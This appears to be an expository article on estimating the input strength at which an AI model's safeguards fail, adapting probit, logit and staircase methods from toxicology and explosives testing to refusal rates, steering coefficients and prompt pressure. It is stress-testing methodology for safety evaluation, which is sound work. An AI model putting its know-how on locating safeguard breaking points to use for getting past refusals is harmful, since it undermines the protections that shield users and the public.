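# Estimating the input strength at which an AI safeguard fails

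## The response curve and the failure threshold

A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system from giving a harmful output, such as training that leads a language model to refuse certain requests, or a filter that screens its answers before the user sees them. A safeguard may work against weak inputs but fail against stronger ones, so we want to estimate how strong an input must be for the safeguard to fail at a stated rate, say half of the time or one time in ten. Statisticians have worked on the same problem for about a century, mostly for experiments that involved dropping weights on explosives or giving poisons to mice.

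A yes-or-no test at one strength does not show the strength at which a safeguard fails. Suppose a tester gives two language models a prompt of modest strength, twenty times each, and both refuse every time. The first model might fail half the time at a slightly greater strength, while the second might still refuse at ten times the strength. The tester cannot tell from these results which model is closer to failing. Twenty refusals also do not mean that the failure rate at the tested strength is zero, because a model that fails on one trial in ten will still refuse twenty times in a row about 12 percent of the time.

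### Trials, the curve and the threshold

The tester varies one quantity, the input strength x. It might be the number of tokens (word fragments) added to a prompt, or the size of a distortion in an image. A trial is one output drawn at one input strength, together with a verdict y: 1 if the safeguard gave way (a failure) and 0 if it held (a refusal). The response curve is the probability of a failure at each strength:

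M(x) = P(y = 1 | x)

The threshold x_p is the input strength at which the failure probability, M(x_p), equals p. The notation comes from *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data* (Joseph, 2004), a statistics paper on choosing test levels one after another. The median threshold, x_0.5, is also called the ED50, for "effective dose".

The value of p that matters depends on the use. Joseph's examples are an explosives designer who wants the shock that makes 99.99 percent of charges fire, and an engineer who wants the force at which a copier feeds more than one sheet only 0.1 percent of the time. Someone deciding whether to release a model will usually care about small values of p, like the copier engineer. Most of the older methods target the median because it is easier to estimate.

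The threshold x_0.5 exists only if the failure rate reaches 50 percent at some input strength. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) applied the ED50 to language models that repeatedly process their own output. The dose was the number of inserted tokens, and the response was a change in where the text ended up, so the paper did not test refusal. When one of its stricter measures of change did not reach 50 percent in the tested range, the paper treated the ED50 for that measure as undefined. The same rule makes sense for safeguards. A tester who never saw a failure rate above 30 percent can say that x_0.5 probably lies beyond the tested range, if it exists at all, but should not report a number for it.

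The greatest strength at which a safeguard held in six trials out of six is simpler to report, but it depends partly on how the test was set up. Explosives testers use a similar limit. In the friction test that the United Nations manual recommends, an operator lowers the load on a sample step by step until six trials in a row produce no reaction. Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, argue that testers should abandon such limits because they depend on the set-up as well as on the explosive. Other tests in the same manual require 3 or 25 trials without a reaction instead of six. The spacing of the loads also affects the result. In simulations of one imaginary explosive, with a curve taken from real friction data, the test classed the material as sensitive 76.6 percent of the time with the manual's default loads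 and 87.6 percent of the time with every intermediate load included.

This defect matters even if the manual uses the limit only to sort materials into sensitive and insensitive, because those two percentages describe exactly that use. A threshold x_p does not have the defect, because it is a property of the curve. A poor design will estimate x_p slowly or imprecisely, but the quantity being estimated is the same under any design.

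The threshold is a position on the strength axis, and the slope is how fast M(x) rises with x, usually measured at the threshold. The two can change independently. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), a theoretical paper on perception, simulated observers who earned different rewards for a correct answer. Larger rewards made the curve steeper, but the estimated threshold stayed at about 0.50 in all four conditions. A safeguard with a shallow slope begins to fail well below its median threshold, and a tester who reports only the median will miss those failures.

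### The probit and logit forms

With a limited number of trials nobody can measure every point on the curve, so testers usually assume a shape with two unknowns and estimate those. The probit form uses the normal distribution:

M(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, μ is the median threshold and σ is the spread. A small σ means a steep curve. At the median the slope is about 0.4/σ. Turning the formula round gives any other threshold:

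x_p = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The logit form replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which is easier to compute. In the version in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, a review of experimental designs, it reads:

M(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(x − μ)))

x_p = μ + (1/θ) log(p/(1 − p))

Again μ is the median threshold, and a larger θ means a steeper curve.

The following table is invented. A tester runs 200 trials at each of five strengths, in arbitrary units, on two models.

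| Input strength | Failures, model A | Failure rate, A | Failures, model B | Failure rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.025 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 168 | 0.84 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 195 | 0.975 | 182 | 0.91 |

The table gives the median threshold directly, with x_0.5 = 60 for both models. The tester needs a fitted curve to find x_0.1, because no row has a failure rate of exactly 10 percent. A probit curve with μ = 60 and σ = 20 passes very close to all five points for model A. Because Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, model A's 10 percent threshold is 60 − 1.28 × 20, or about 34. A curve with μ = 60 and σ = 30 fits model B, which puts its 10 percent threshold at about 22. Model B's 10 percent threshold is therefore about a third lower than model A's, even though the two models have the same ED50.

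A logit curve for model A, with θ at about 0.083, puts the 10 percent threshold at 33.5, nearly the same as the probit curve does. But at p = 0.01, the probit curve puts the threshold at 13.5 and the logit curve puts it at 4.6. Both figures are below the lowest strength tested, so the data in the table cannot show which is right.

The strength in these formulas can be on a transformed scale, such as a logarithm. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, worked out the probit method for poisons and found that plain doses seldom gave a straight line on the probit scale, but the logarithm of the dose did in the great majority of cases. The April 1959 draft of the National Bureau of Standards' *Manual on Experimental Statistics for Ordnance Engineers*, written for the US Army, includes a real example. Engineers tested 132 electrical fuzes at eleven peak voltages and counted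 how many fired in time. None fired at 15 volts, 6 of 13 fired at 25 volts, and all 11 fired at 60 volts. The manual's line is −4.6812 + 6.703 log₁₀(volts), on a probit scale where 5 stands for the median. This gives a median threshold of about 27.8 volts and a 10 percent threshold of about 17.9 volts.

Thresholds are also practical to report because they can be converted from the log scale to volts. According to the manual, taking the antilogarithm of an estimated percentile gives a sound estimate of the percentile in volts, but this does not work for a mean or a standard deviation.

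### Where the methods came from

Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, criticised a loose definition in toxicology. Pharmacologists rated poisons by a "minimal lethal dose" without saying how many animals it had to kill. Some meant the dose that kills an occasional animal, others the dose that kills half, and others the dose that kills all of them. The largest of these doses was 3.85 times the smallest for cocaine in mice, and about 20 times the smallest for dysentery toxin. Trevan proposed replacing the term with the median lethal dose, LD50, and using LD25 and LD75 for the doses that kill 25% and 75% of animals. In the notation used here, LD50, LD25 and LD75 are x_0.5, x_0.25 and x_0.75.

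He also calculated how imprecise an estimate from a few animals is. If one mouse in a pair dies of cocaine and the other survives, the dose could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9 milligrams. Even among thirty mice all given exactly the median lethal dose, the death rate may be up to 27 percentage points above or below 50%.

Ordnance engineers had the same statistical problem. They dropped a weight on powder from various heights and noted whether it exploded. In armour tests, the strength is the projectile's speed, and the outcome is whether it penetrates the armour. Speed is harder to control than height. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, an experimenter who wants 2,000 feet per second gets anything from 1,975 to 2,020, and may have to analyse the actual speeds instead of the intended ones. In 1948, Finney and Stevens treated insecticide trials, biological assays and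 the detonation of explosives as one estimation problem.

In psychology, the response curve is called a psychometric curve. Psychologists measure it by varying the brightness of a light or the loudness of a tone and recording whether a person notices it. Researchers later applied the idea to machine vision. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) fitted logistic curves to models that match pictures of the same person, and defined the threshold as the distortion at which a model keeps half of its undistorted accuracy. This threshold is close to x_0.5 but not the same. If a model is right on 80 percent of clean images, its threshold is where accuracy falls to 40 percent, so it fails on 60 percent of trials there rather than 50 percent.

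In all these fields, trials use up money or lives, and a trial far from the threshold is mostly wasted. Of the 132 fuzes in the Army example, 35 were tested at voltages where either none or all fired. Those trials helped to fix the ends of the curve but gave little information about the median. Trevan advised testers to close in on the median dose by testing successive groups. The National Bureau of Standards described a design that tests one specimen at a time, raising the level one step after a non-response and lowering it one step after a response. A design like this needs quick results and a level that is easy to change, and tests on a language model usually meet both conditions.

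### Single-use specimens and repeatable prompts

The older methods nevertheless rest on assumptions that do not fit a language model well. The National Bureau of Standards defines a sensitivity test partly by the fact that each trial destroys the specimen or changes it permanently. Powder that fails to explode may be packed more tightly by the blow, so the engineer cannot test it again from a greater height. The Bureau also assumes that each specimen has a fixed, unobservable critical level, and that it explodes if the blow exceeds that level and not otherwise. Bliss made the same assumption about animals. On this view the S-shape of M(x) comes entirely from differences between individuals, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their hidden thresholds.

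Even for animals, some researchers doubted that each individual has a fixed threshold. Trevan thought that an animal's lethal dose probably varied from one day to the next. Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The individual tolerance concept is not the sole explanation*, tested the fixed-threshold account against a rival one, in which death is random and every individual has the same risk at a given dose. In one experiment they used an anaesthetic so they could expose the same 40 zebrafish in five trials and check whether the fish succumbed in the same order each time. Across all their experiments, they found that neither account was the sole or dominant explanation for the probit curve.

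The check is easy to run on a language model. A tester can give the same model the same prompt thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier trials don't affect later ones, and the answers may differ because the model picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found prompts whose responses flipped between refusal and compliance when only the random seed or the temperature changed (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Classifying prompts from a single trial put 7.6 percent of them in the wrong class. The paper recommends at least three trials per prompt. That may be enough to sort prompts into two classes, but three trials can only give an observed failure rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is far too coarse for placing a point on a response curve.

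With one trial, the observed failure rate for a prompt can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates that started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. That is a little too strong, because if the trials are independent, running only a few does not lower the observed rate on average. But when failures are rare, a tester who makes one short run will usually see no failures.

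The same value of M(x) can therefore describe two different situations. Suppose that, over a large set of prompts, half of all trials fail at a given strength. Half of the prompts may fail every time and the other half never, as in the fixed-threshold picture, or every prompt may fail half of the time. With one trial per prompt, both cases produce the same data. A second trial on each prompt distinguishes them, because the two verdicts always match in the first case but match only half of the time in the second.

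Real models can fall anywhere in between, and the probit form can accommodate that. Suppose the threshold in force on a given trial is μ, plus an amount that belongs to the prompt, plus an amount that changes from trial to trial. If both amounts are normal and independent, with standard deviations σ_b between prompts and σ_w within one prompt, the curve over all prompts is still a probit curve, and its spread satisfies

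σ² = σ_b² + σ_w²

An engineer who destroys each specimen can estimate only the sum. A tester who repeats prompts can estimate both parts.

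## Measuring input strength for prompts and perturbations

The threshold x_p is a position on a scale of input strength, so it is only as meaningful as that scale. In explosives testing, x is the height from which a weight is dropped, which already has a unit and can be measured with a ruler. Inputs to a language model often have no established unit of strength, so the tester has to build a scale first.

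### What an axis needs

The failure probability M(x) should rise with x, or at least never fall. If M(x) rises above 50 percent at x = 30 and falls back below it at x = 80, two strengths satisfy the definition of x_0.5. A tester who starts at 90 and raises the strength after each refusal will usually move further from both.

Some definitions of input strength guarantee that the failure probability never falls as strength increases. Suppose a tester tries every perturbation on a fixed list up to size x, and counts a failure if any of them defeats the safeguard. Every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2, so the failure probability cannot go down. If the tester instead applies a single perturbation of size exactly x, the probability could fall as x increases, and the tester needs trials at several strengths to find out whether it rises.

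Steps on the scale should also be comparable in size. A probit curve has one spread σ for the whole scale, which makes sense only if going from 20 to 30 is the same kind of change as going from 70 to 80. Equal steps need not have equal effects, because the tester can transform the scale. Bliss took logarithms of doses, which he could do only because a milligram is the same amount at every dose.

Everything other than x should stay fixed, including the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separately measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses any request. Changing the system prompt had some effect on the first and a larger, more consistent effect on the second. Changing it between runs may therefore shift the measured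 threshold even though the safeguard is the same.

Changing the system prompt can change a model's refusal rate by a large amount. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of biology research prompts, and reran 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. The largest of these changes covers most of a response curve.

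Four kinds of axis are available for language models and image models, and they differ mainly in whether they have a unit.

| Kind of axis | Example | Unit | What a threshold on it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | Distance between an image and its altered copy | Yes, once the tester states the norm | A distance |
| Count | Added tokens, turns of conversation | Yes, in whole numbers | A number of tokens or turns |
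| Written levels | Harm levels, pressure levels | No, only an order | The two levels between which the rate crosses p |
| Steering coefficient | Length of a vector added inside the model | Yes within one model, but not shared between models | A length that applies to that model |

### Norms and counts

A norm is a rule that gives the size of a change as one number. If an image is stored as d values and the tester changes them by δ₁ to δ_d, two common norms are the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm:

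‖δ‖_∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

In an image with 10,000 values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. The two changes are equally strong by the Euclidean norm, but the second is 100 times stronger by the maximum norm. Anyone reporting that x_0.5 is 0.8 therefore has to name the norm and the range of the stored values. They should also say how the tester chose the direction of the change, because random noise and a change chosen to do damage can be the same size but have very different effects.

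A tester cannot change a word by a numerical amount such as 0.01. They can make such changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most of the resulting lists do not correspond to anything a user could type.

Counts suit text better. Token counts have a true zero, and 200 added tokens are twice as many as 100. The study of recursive loops described earlier used this kind of axis, though it did not score refusal. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same passage may be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. A comparison between models should therefore count characters, or count tokens with the same tokenizer throughout.

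Conversation turns are easy to count but harder to standardize, because their content varies. One of the experiments below suggests that this content can matter more than the number of turns. A tester who wants a threshold in turns should decide in advance what kind of text each turn will contain.

Counts also restrict x to whole numbers. If the failure rate is 45 percent after three turns and 60 percent after four, the median threshold lies between three and four turns. A fitted curve might put it at 3.3, which is useful for comparing two models, although a tester can't run a conversation with 3.3 turns.

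### Levels written by people

Harm levels and pressure levels are ordinal scales, which have an order but no unit. A person writes or selects the prompts and ranks them, so level 4 is above level 3, but nobody knows by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts.

An order is enough to locate a threshold roughly. Suppose the tester renumbers the levels using any increasing function, z = g(x). The new threshold is

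z_p = g(x_p)

so it stays in the same place in the order. If the failure rate crossed 50 percent between the second and third levels before the renumbering, it still does afterwards. The slope of the curve, the spread σ and the distance between two models' thresholds all change with the numbering, so a tester should not report any of them for an ordinal axis. The tester can still compare two models at the same level, or check whether the failure rate rises from each level to the next.

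Weidener and colleagues made one of the more careful ordinal axes. They wrote 47 matched sets of three prompts on protein design. The prompts in a set pose the same task, but each targets a protein from a different risk tier. The researchers assigned the tiers using fixed rules based on public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms, and checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between tiers. In May 2026, they ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models with the same system prompt, and had other language models classify the answers. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in refusal. Its first row leaves out one model, Nemotron 3 Super 120B, which the researchers added after the main run.

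| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models pooled | 20.0 | 33.6 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The model complies less often as the risk rises, so a tester would have to number the tiers from most to least dangerous to match the convention that M(x) rises with x. Even then, the threshold would mean something different from those discussed so far, because complying with a request in the least dangerous tier is correct and not a safeguard failure. A harm axis shows how dangerous a request must be before the model starts to refuse, but it doesn't measure how much pressure would make the model stop refusing.

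For Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.20, the refusal rate crosses 50 percent between the lowest and middle tiers. Opus 4.5 refuses more often than Grok at every tier. GPT-5.4 Mini does not reach 50 percent at any tier. Extending a straight line through its last two points would put the crossing at tier 3.3, but if the tiers had been numbered 1, 2 and 10, the same line would give 12.4, so neither number is meaningful.

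The pooled refusal rate rises at each step, but six of the 19 models have a step where their own rate falls. For five of them, the fall is less than two percentage points. The sixth, GPT-5.5, drops by six points between the lowest and middle tiers, and Weidener and colleagues trace this to four kinds of design task in which it refused the riskier version less often. The drop could also be due to chance. Each model had about 235 trials per tier, so six points is only about 1.3 standard errors if all the trials were independent, and five repeats of the same prompt are probably not.

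*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used a finer scale of five harm levels. It mainly tested whether models can predict their own refusals, but its data also show how refusal rates change with harm level. The study gave GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 300 base requests on ten topics, along with two paraphrases of each request. The refusal rate was 0.3 percent at level 3 and 57 percent at level 4. More than half of the rise happened between these two levels, and the study had no prompts in between. To locate the threshold, a tester would need to write prompts at intermediate harm levels.

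The level 5 requests, at the top of this scale, came from AdvBench, an existing public collection of harmful requests. If refusal differs between levels 4 and 5, the cause may be the greater harm or the different style of writing.

Gondil also found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and concluded that models switch rather sharply from almost always complying to almost always refusing. The design cannot support that conclusion, because with three versions of each request, no observed rate can fall between 1/3 and 2/3. The 40 to 60 percent band would have been nearly empty however the models behaved. Agreement among the three versions is more informative. All three got the same verdict for 75 percent of requests on GPT-5.2 and for 87 to 89 percent on the Claude models, but even a request with a true refusal rate of 50 percent would get three matching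 verdicts a quarter of the time.

Pressure is closer to what a safeguard tester wants to vary. An informal experiment in 2026 used five system prompts to press eight models, with increasing force, to answer questions about things that do not exist, and recorded whether the models declined to invent an answer. This measures fabrication, and a model that gives way on this test might still refuse harmful requests under the same pressure.

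Across the five levels, the models declined to invent an answer 87.6, 90.7, 64.7, 53.7 and 51.5 percent of the time. Most of the drop came at the third level, which also introduced a kind of instruction that the first two lacked, so it is unclear whether the models responded to greater pressure or to the new instruction. If they responded to the instruction, the five prompts are five different conditions, and ranking them by pressure tells us little.

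The same experiment tested whether earlier turns of conversation add to the pressure. Three turns of factual questions before the test question barely changed the result, from 53.7 to 54.3 percent. The same number of turns of real geography questions raised it to 72.2 percent. An AI agent ran the experiment, and its two scoring methods agreed only moderately, so the exact figures need replication.

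### Steering coefficients

With an open model, a tester can change the computation inside the model and leave the prompt alone. As a language model processes text, it passes along a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector v is a direction in the space of those numbers, which researchers usually find by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding it with coefficient α gives

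h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list and h′ the altered one. If v has length 1, the coefficient is simply the Euclidean length of the change, so it has a unit and a true zero. It can also take any value, which makes it the easiest of the four axes to set precisely. No ordinary user can apply it, however.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured how four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters respond to a range of steering coefficients, both at full precision and in two compressed forms. They had planned to include refusal but dropped it, and reported results for sentiment and the length of the model's reasoning. Steering toward longer reasoning had a gradual effect at first. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median length rose from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient α went from 0 to 40. At higher coefficients, outputs began to reach the 2,048-token limit, and eventually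 none finished properly.

Steering toward shorter reasoning made the outputs 12 to 30 percent shorter, depending on the model. The reduction then leveled off until, at stronger settings, the outputs suddenly became empty. Compression hardly changed this pattern. The test used about ten prompts at each coefficient and a fairly coarse grid, so "suddenly" means within about one grid step. A finer grid might show a short, steep slope.

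Someone measuring refusal would need to check for the same collapse. An empty or garbled answer contains nothing harmful, so a judge with only two verdicts would probably record a refusal. The measured failure rate would then rise with strength but fall as the model broke down, and the safeguard would appear to recover.

Bhandari and Wade encountered a version of this problem when they tried to find the coefficient that produced half of the largest effect. For three of the four models, their rule counted the collapse to zero tokens as the largest effect. In all 60 runs, the estimated halfway point fell on the edge of the collapse. They corrected the rule by excluding any coefficient at which more than 10 percent of outputs were broken. Safeguard testers could similarly record broken outputs as a separate category and report the threshold only for the range where such outputs are rare.

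The coefficient is also hard to compare between models because their activations have very different typical lengths. The last column of this table shows the largest usable coefficient for lengthening reported by Bhandari and Wade, divided by the average activation length at the steered layer.

| Model | Largest usable coefficient | Average activation length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
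| Gemma-2-9B | 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |

The raw coefficients differ by a factor of 50, and the ratios by a factor of about six. Dividing by the activation length therefore removes most of the difference between models. The remainder may be a real difference in how much disturbance each model tolerates, which a test should detect.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a similar unit-free ratio in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They steered 14 models along five moral directions, such as care and fairness, and scored the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and direction, the scores changed almost linearly with steering strength. This is compatible with the much less regular collapse in reasoning length. The questionnaire score was an average rating calculated from the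 model's probabilities, which can shift smoothly even if the most likely answer stays the same. The researchers also chose the layer to steer in each model partly for its orderly dose-response, which favours linear results.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured refusal itself in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. But they steered models toward refusing, so the safeguard gets stronger as the steering coefficient rises. They derived eleven directions from different types of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. They tested 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set.

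On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate rose at every step from α = 10 to 30 to 60, for all eleven directions. With the main safety direction, refusal rose from 66 to 89 to 100 percent on harmful prompts and from 49 to 70 to 100 percent on harmless ones, so at α = 60 the model refused everything. A refusal threshold measured in α is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

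The curve was less orderly on a Llama model. As the coefficient rose from 1.0 to 1.2, refusal of harmful prompts fell for seven of the eleven directions, in one case from 97 to 77 percent. Broken output like that found by Bhandari and Wade could have caused this, but we cannot tell from refusal rates alone.

Joad and colleagues also chose a working strength for each model by taking the smallest coefficient on a short list that gave at least 90 percent refusal of harmful prompts without too many refusals of harmless ones. This gives only a rough estimate of the threshold. If, for example, 30 is too weak and the next value, 60, is strong enough, the threshold could be anywhere between them. In their main experiments they used a coefficient of 100 for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama.

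### An adversary who chooses another axis

The main objection to all of these measurements is that an adversary can change the input in ways the tester did not measure. A safeguard might work until someone adds 5,000 tokens to a prompt, yet fail after a small change of another kind. The tester also cannot convert between scales, because 5,000 tokens and level 3 on a pressure scale have no common unit.

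Some evidence suggests that results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. In the data of Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 refused more often overall than GPT-5.5 (75.0 percent against 65.8 percent). On tasks that involved writing analysis scripts, however, GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 less than half the time. Testing only scripting tasks would therefore have reversed the two models' overall ranking. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of older GPT-4-series models, likewise recommends testing refusal on groups of similar prompts and across several categories of request, because isolated results can mislead.

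The steering results of Joad and colleagues point partly the other way. Their eleven directions were geometrically distinct, but each produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The researchers compare this to a single control knob. If inputs from outside also act through a shared mechanism, a threshold on one axis would give some information about thresholds on the others. But a shared trade-off does not imply a shared threshold. On the Llama model, a coefficient of 1.0 produced between 56 and 98 percent refusal of harmful prompts, depending on the direction.

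The objection seems right about high thresholds. A safeguard that withstands great strength on one axis may be weak on another, and no number of trials on the first axis will reveal that weakness. A low threshold, however, shows a real weakness that an adversary could use. If a safeguard fails half of the time at 50 added tokens, the easiest attack may be easier than that but can't be harder.

A single axis is also good enough for detecting change, as in regression testing, where a developer repeats the same test on every new version to see whether anything has got worse. Weidener and colleagues gave identical prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, with only three of 703 matched trials changing to a refusal and three changing away from one. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed to a refusal and one changed the other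 way. The refusal rate rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent in the lowest risk tier and was already 100 percent in the highest. This finding holds whether or not the risk tiers resemble anything an adversary would do.

For such comparisons to work, the tester has to declare beforehand what x is, how it is measured, what stays fixed and over what range the curve is expected to rise. Otherwise a developer could try several axes and report the one on which the new version looks best.

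### Estimating a boundary instead of a point

A tester who is worried about two axes can vary both in one experiment. Armour testers do this because a projectile's chance of penetrating depends on the angle at which it hits as well as on its speed. Johnson, Freeman and Chen (2016), in *Tutorial on Sensitivity Testing in Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, extend the logit curve to two factors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

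Here p is the probability of penetration, x₁ the angle and x₂ the speed. Setting p to 0.5 makes the left side zero, which gives the median threshold for speed at any angle:

x₂ = −(β₀ + β₁x₁)/β₂

The median speed rises in a straight line with the angle of the shot. In the example, it is 1,392 feet per second for a head-on shot and 1,932 for a shot at 45 degrees, so each extra degree adds 12 feet per second. A single threshold would be one point on this line, which separates the combinations of speed and angle that usually penetrate from those that usually do not.

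The simplest way to find the boundary is to run a separate one-factor test at each angle. Johnson and colleagues call this "brute force", and it can waste trials. They compared three 30-shot designs, scoring each on how precisely it estimates all the coefficients together, with the best possible design scoring 1. Ten shots at each of three angles, at the speeds that are best for a one-factor test, scored 0.600. Fifteen shots at each of the two extreme angles scored 0.896. The best design also used only the extreme angles, with speeds slightly closer to the median.

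These scores apply when the tester already knows the curve, and the practical gains are smaller. In simulations where the tester had to estimate the curve during the test, searching over two factors instead of one to choose the next shot made no difference after 60 shots, but raised the median score from 0.76 to 0.81 after 120. A Bayesian design by Dror and Steinberg, which starts from a prior guess about the coefficients, scored slightly higher, with 0.70 after 60 shots and 0.82 after 120.

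A tester who uses only the extreme angles would also not notice if the true boundary were curved, because a straight line fits any two points. The score does not measure this drawback, and the middle angle looks inefficient because the calculation assumes the boundary is straight. That assumption is doubtful for language models. In the informal experiment on pressure, going from the fourth to the fifth level made almost no difference for geography questions, but in a smaller set of medical, legal and technical questions it cut the rate of declining from 70.5 to 44.8 percent. If that result holds up, the effect of pressure depends on the topic, and a model that simply adds the effects of pressure and topic would be wrong.

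More flexible methods can fit a curved boundary. *Sequential Design for Quantile Estimation in Multifactor Sensitivity Experiments* (2025) looks for combinations of three factors at which vapour bubbles form around an underwater wing half of the time. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby combinations have similar probabilities but the shape of the boundary is not fixed in advance. The paper also notes that multifactor experiments of this kind have received little attention. Because the shape is not fixed, such a method generally needs trials spread over more of the space, which grows quickly with the number of factors. Five strengths on each of three axes already make 125 combinations.

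These designs can also include ordered levels, as long as the tester doesn't treat the levels as numbers. Johnson and colleagues show a plan with separate sets of speed tests for small, medium and large armour plates. A tester of language models could treat harm levels the same way and estimate a threshold in added tokens for each one. Suppose the median threshold was 250 tokens for level 3 requests and 900 tokens for level 4 requests. The tester could then say that the safeguard withstands 650 more tokens at level 4, without deciding how far apart the two levels are.

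## Staircase designs

In a staircase design, the tester uses each verdict to choose the next input strength, going lower after a failure and higher after one or more refusals. With a fixed plan, the tester chooses every strength before the first trial. Anderson, McCarthy and Tukey described a staircase method in a US Navy report in 1946, and Dixon and Mood published the best-known version in 1948. Explosives testers call it the Bruceton test, and statisticians call it the up-and-down method.

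### The up-and-down rule

The National Bureau of Standards explained the 1948 rule to Army engineers. It comes down to five steps:

1. Guess the median threshold x_0.5 and the spread σ.
2. Mark out equally spaced strengths on both sides of the guessed median, one guessed σ apart. This distance is the step, d.
3. Run the first trial at the guessed median.
4. After a failure, run the next trial one step lower. After a refusal, run it one step higher.
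5. Stop after a number of trials chosen in advance.

At strength x the staircase goes up with probability 1 − M(x) and down with probability M(x), so the average move is

d(1 − M(x)) − dM(x) = d(1 − 2M(x))

The expected change in input strength is positive below the median threshold x_0.5, zero at it and negative above it. The further the tested strength is from the median, the more likely it is to move back toward the median after the next verdict.

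Model A from the first section, with a median threshold of 60 and a spread of 20, shows how strong this pull is when the step is 20. Over a long run, the staircase goes up from 60 to 80 as often as it comes back down. It goes up after 50 percent of the trials at 60 and comes down after 84 percent of the trials at 80, so it runs about 60 percent as many trials at 80 as at 60. The same calculation for the other strengths puts about 42 percent of all trials at 60, 25 percent at each of 40 and 80, and 4 percent at each of 20 and 100.

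Concentrating the trials like this reduces the number needed. *Staircase bioassay* (1991) reports that up-and-down designs can match the precision of fixed designs in estimating the median while using as few as one-fifth of the subjects. This is presumably a best case, in which the fixed design tests many subjects far from the median. For model A, large-sample formulas imply that a staircase provides only about 1.4 times as much information about the median per trial as the five equal groups in the first section's table. But the strengths in that table were already centred on the median, and a tester who does not know the median will rarely place them so well.

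### A twelve-trial example

The following run is invented. The step is 1, R stands for a refusal and F for a failure:

4R 5R 6F 5R 6F 5F 4R 5R 6R 7F 6F 5R

Dixon and Mood's estimate uses only the less common outcome, which here is failure (five failures and seven refusals). The tester numbers the strengths upward, starting with j = 0 at the lowest strength that produced a failure, then adds up two columns.

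| Strength | Refusals | Failures | j | j × failures | j² × failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | n = 5 | | A = 5 | B = 7 |

If x₀ is the lowest strength with a failure, the estimated median threshold is

x_0.5 ≈ x₀ + d(A/n − 1/2) = 5 + 1 × (5/5 − 1/2) = 5.5

and the estimated spread is

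σ ≈ 1.620 d ((nB − A²)/n² + 0.029) = 1.620 × ((35 − 25)/25 + 0.029) = 1.620 × 0.429 ≈ 0.70

The first formula takes the average strength of the failures, which is 6, and subtracts half a step to get 5.5. The half step is needed because the refusals follow nearly the same pattern as the failures, one step lower, and the median estimate lies halfway between the two. The patterns nearly match because the staircase climbs from 5 to 6 only after a refusal at 5 and returns only after a failure at 6, so the numbers of refusals at 5 and failures at 6 can differ by at most one (here they are 4 and 3). If refusals had been rarer, the tester would have counted them instead and added half a step. Doing so here anyway gives 4 + (6/7 + 1/2), or 5.36, which is close to 5.5.

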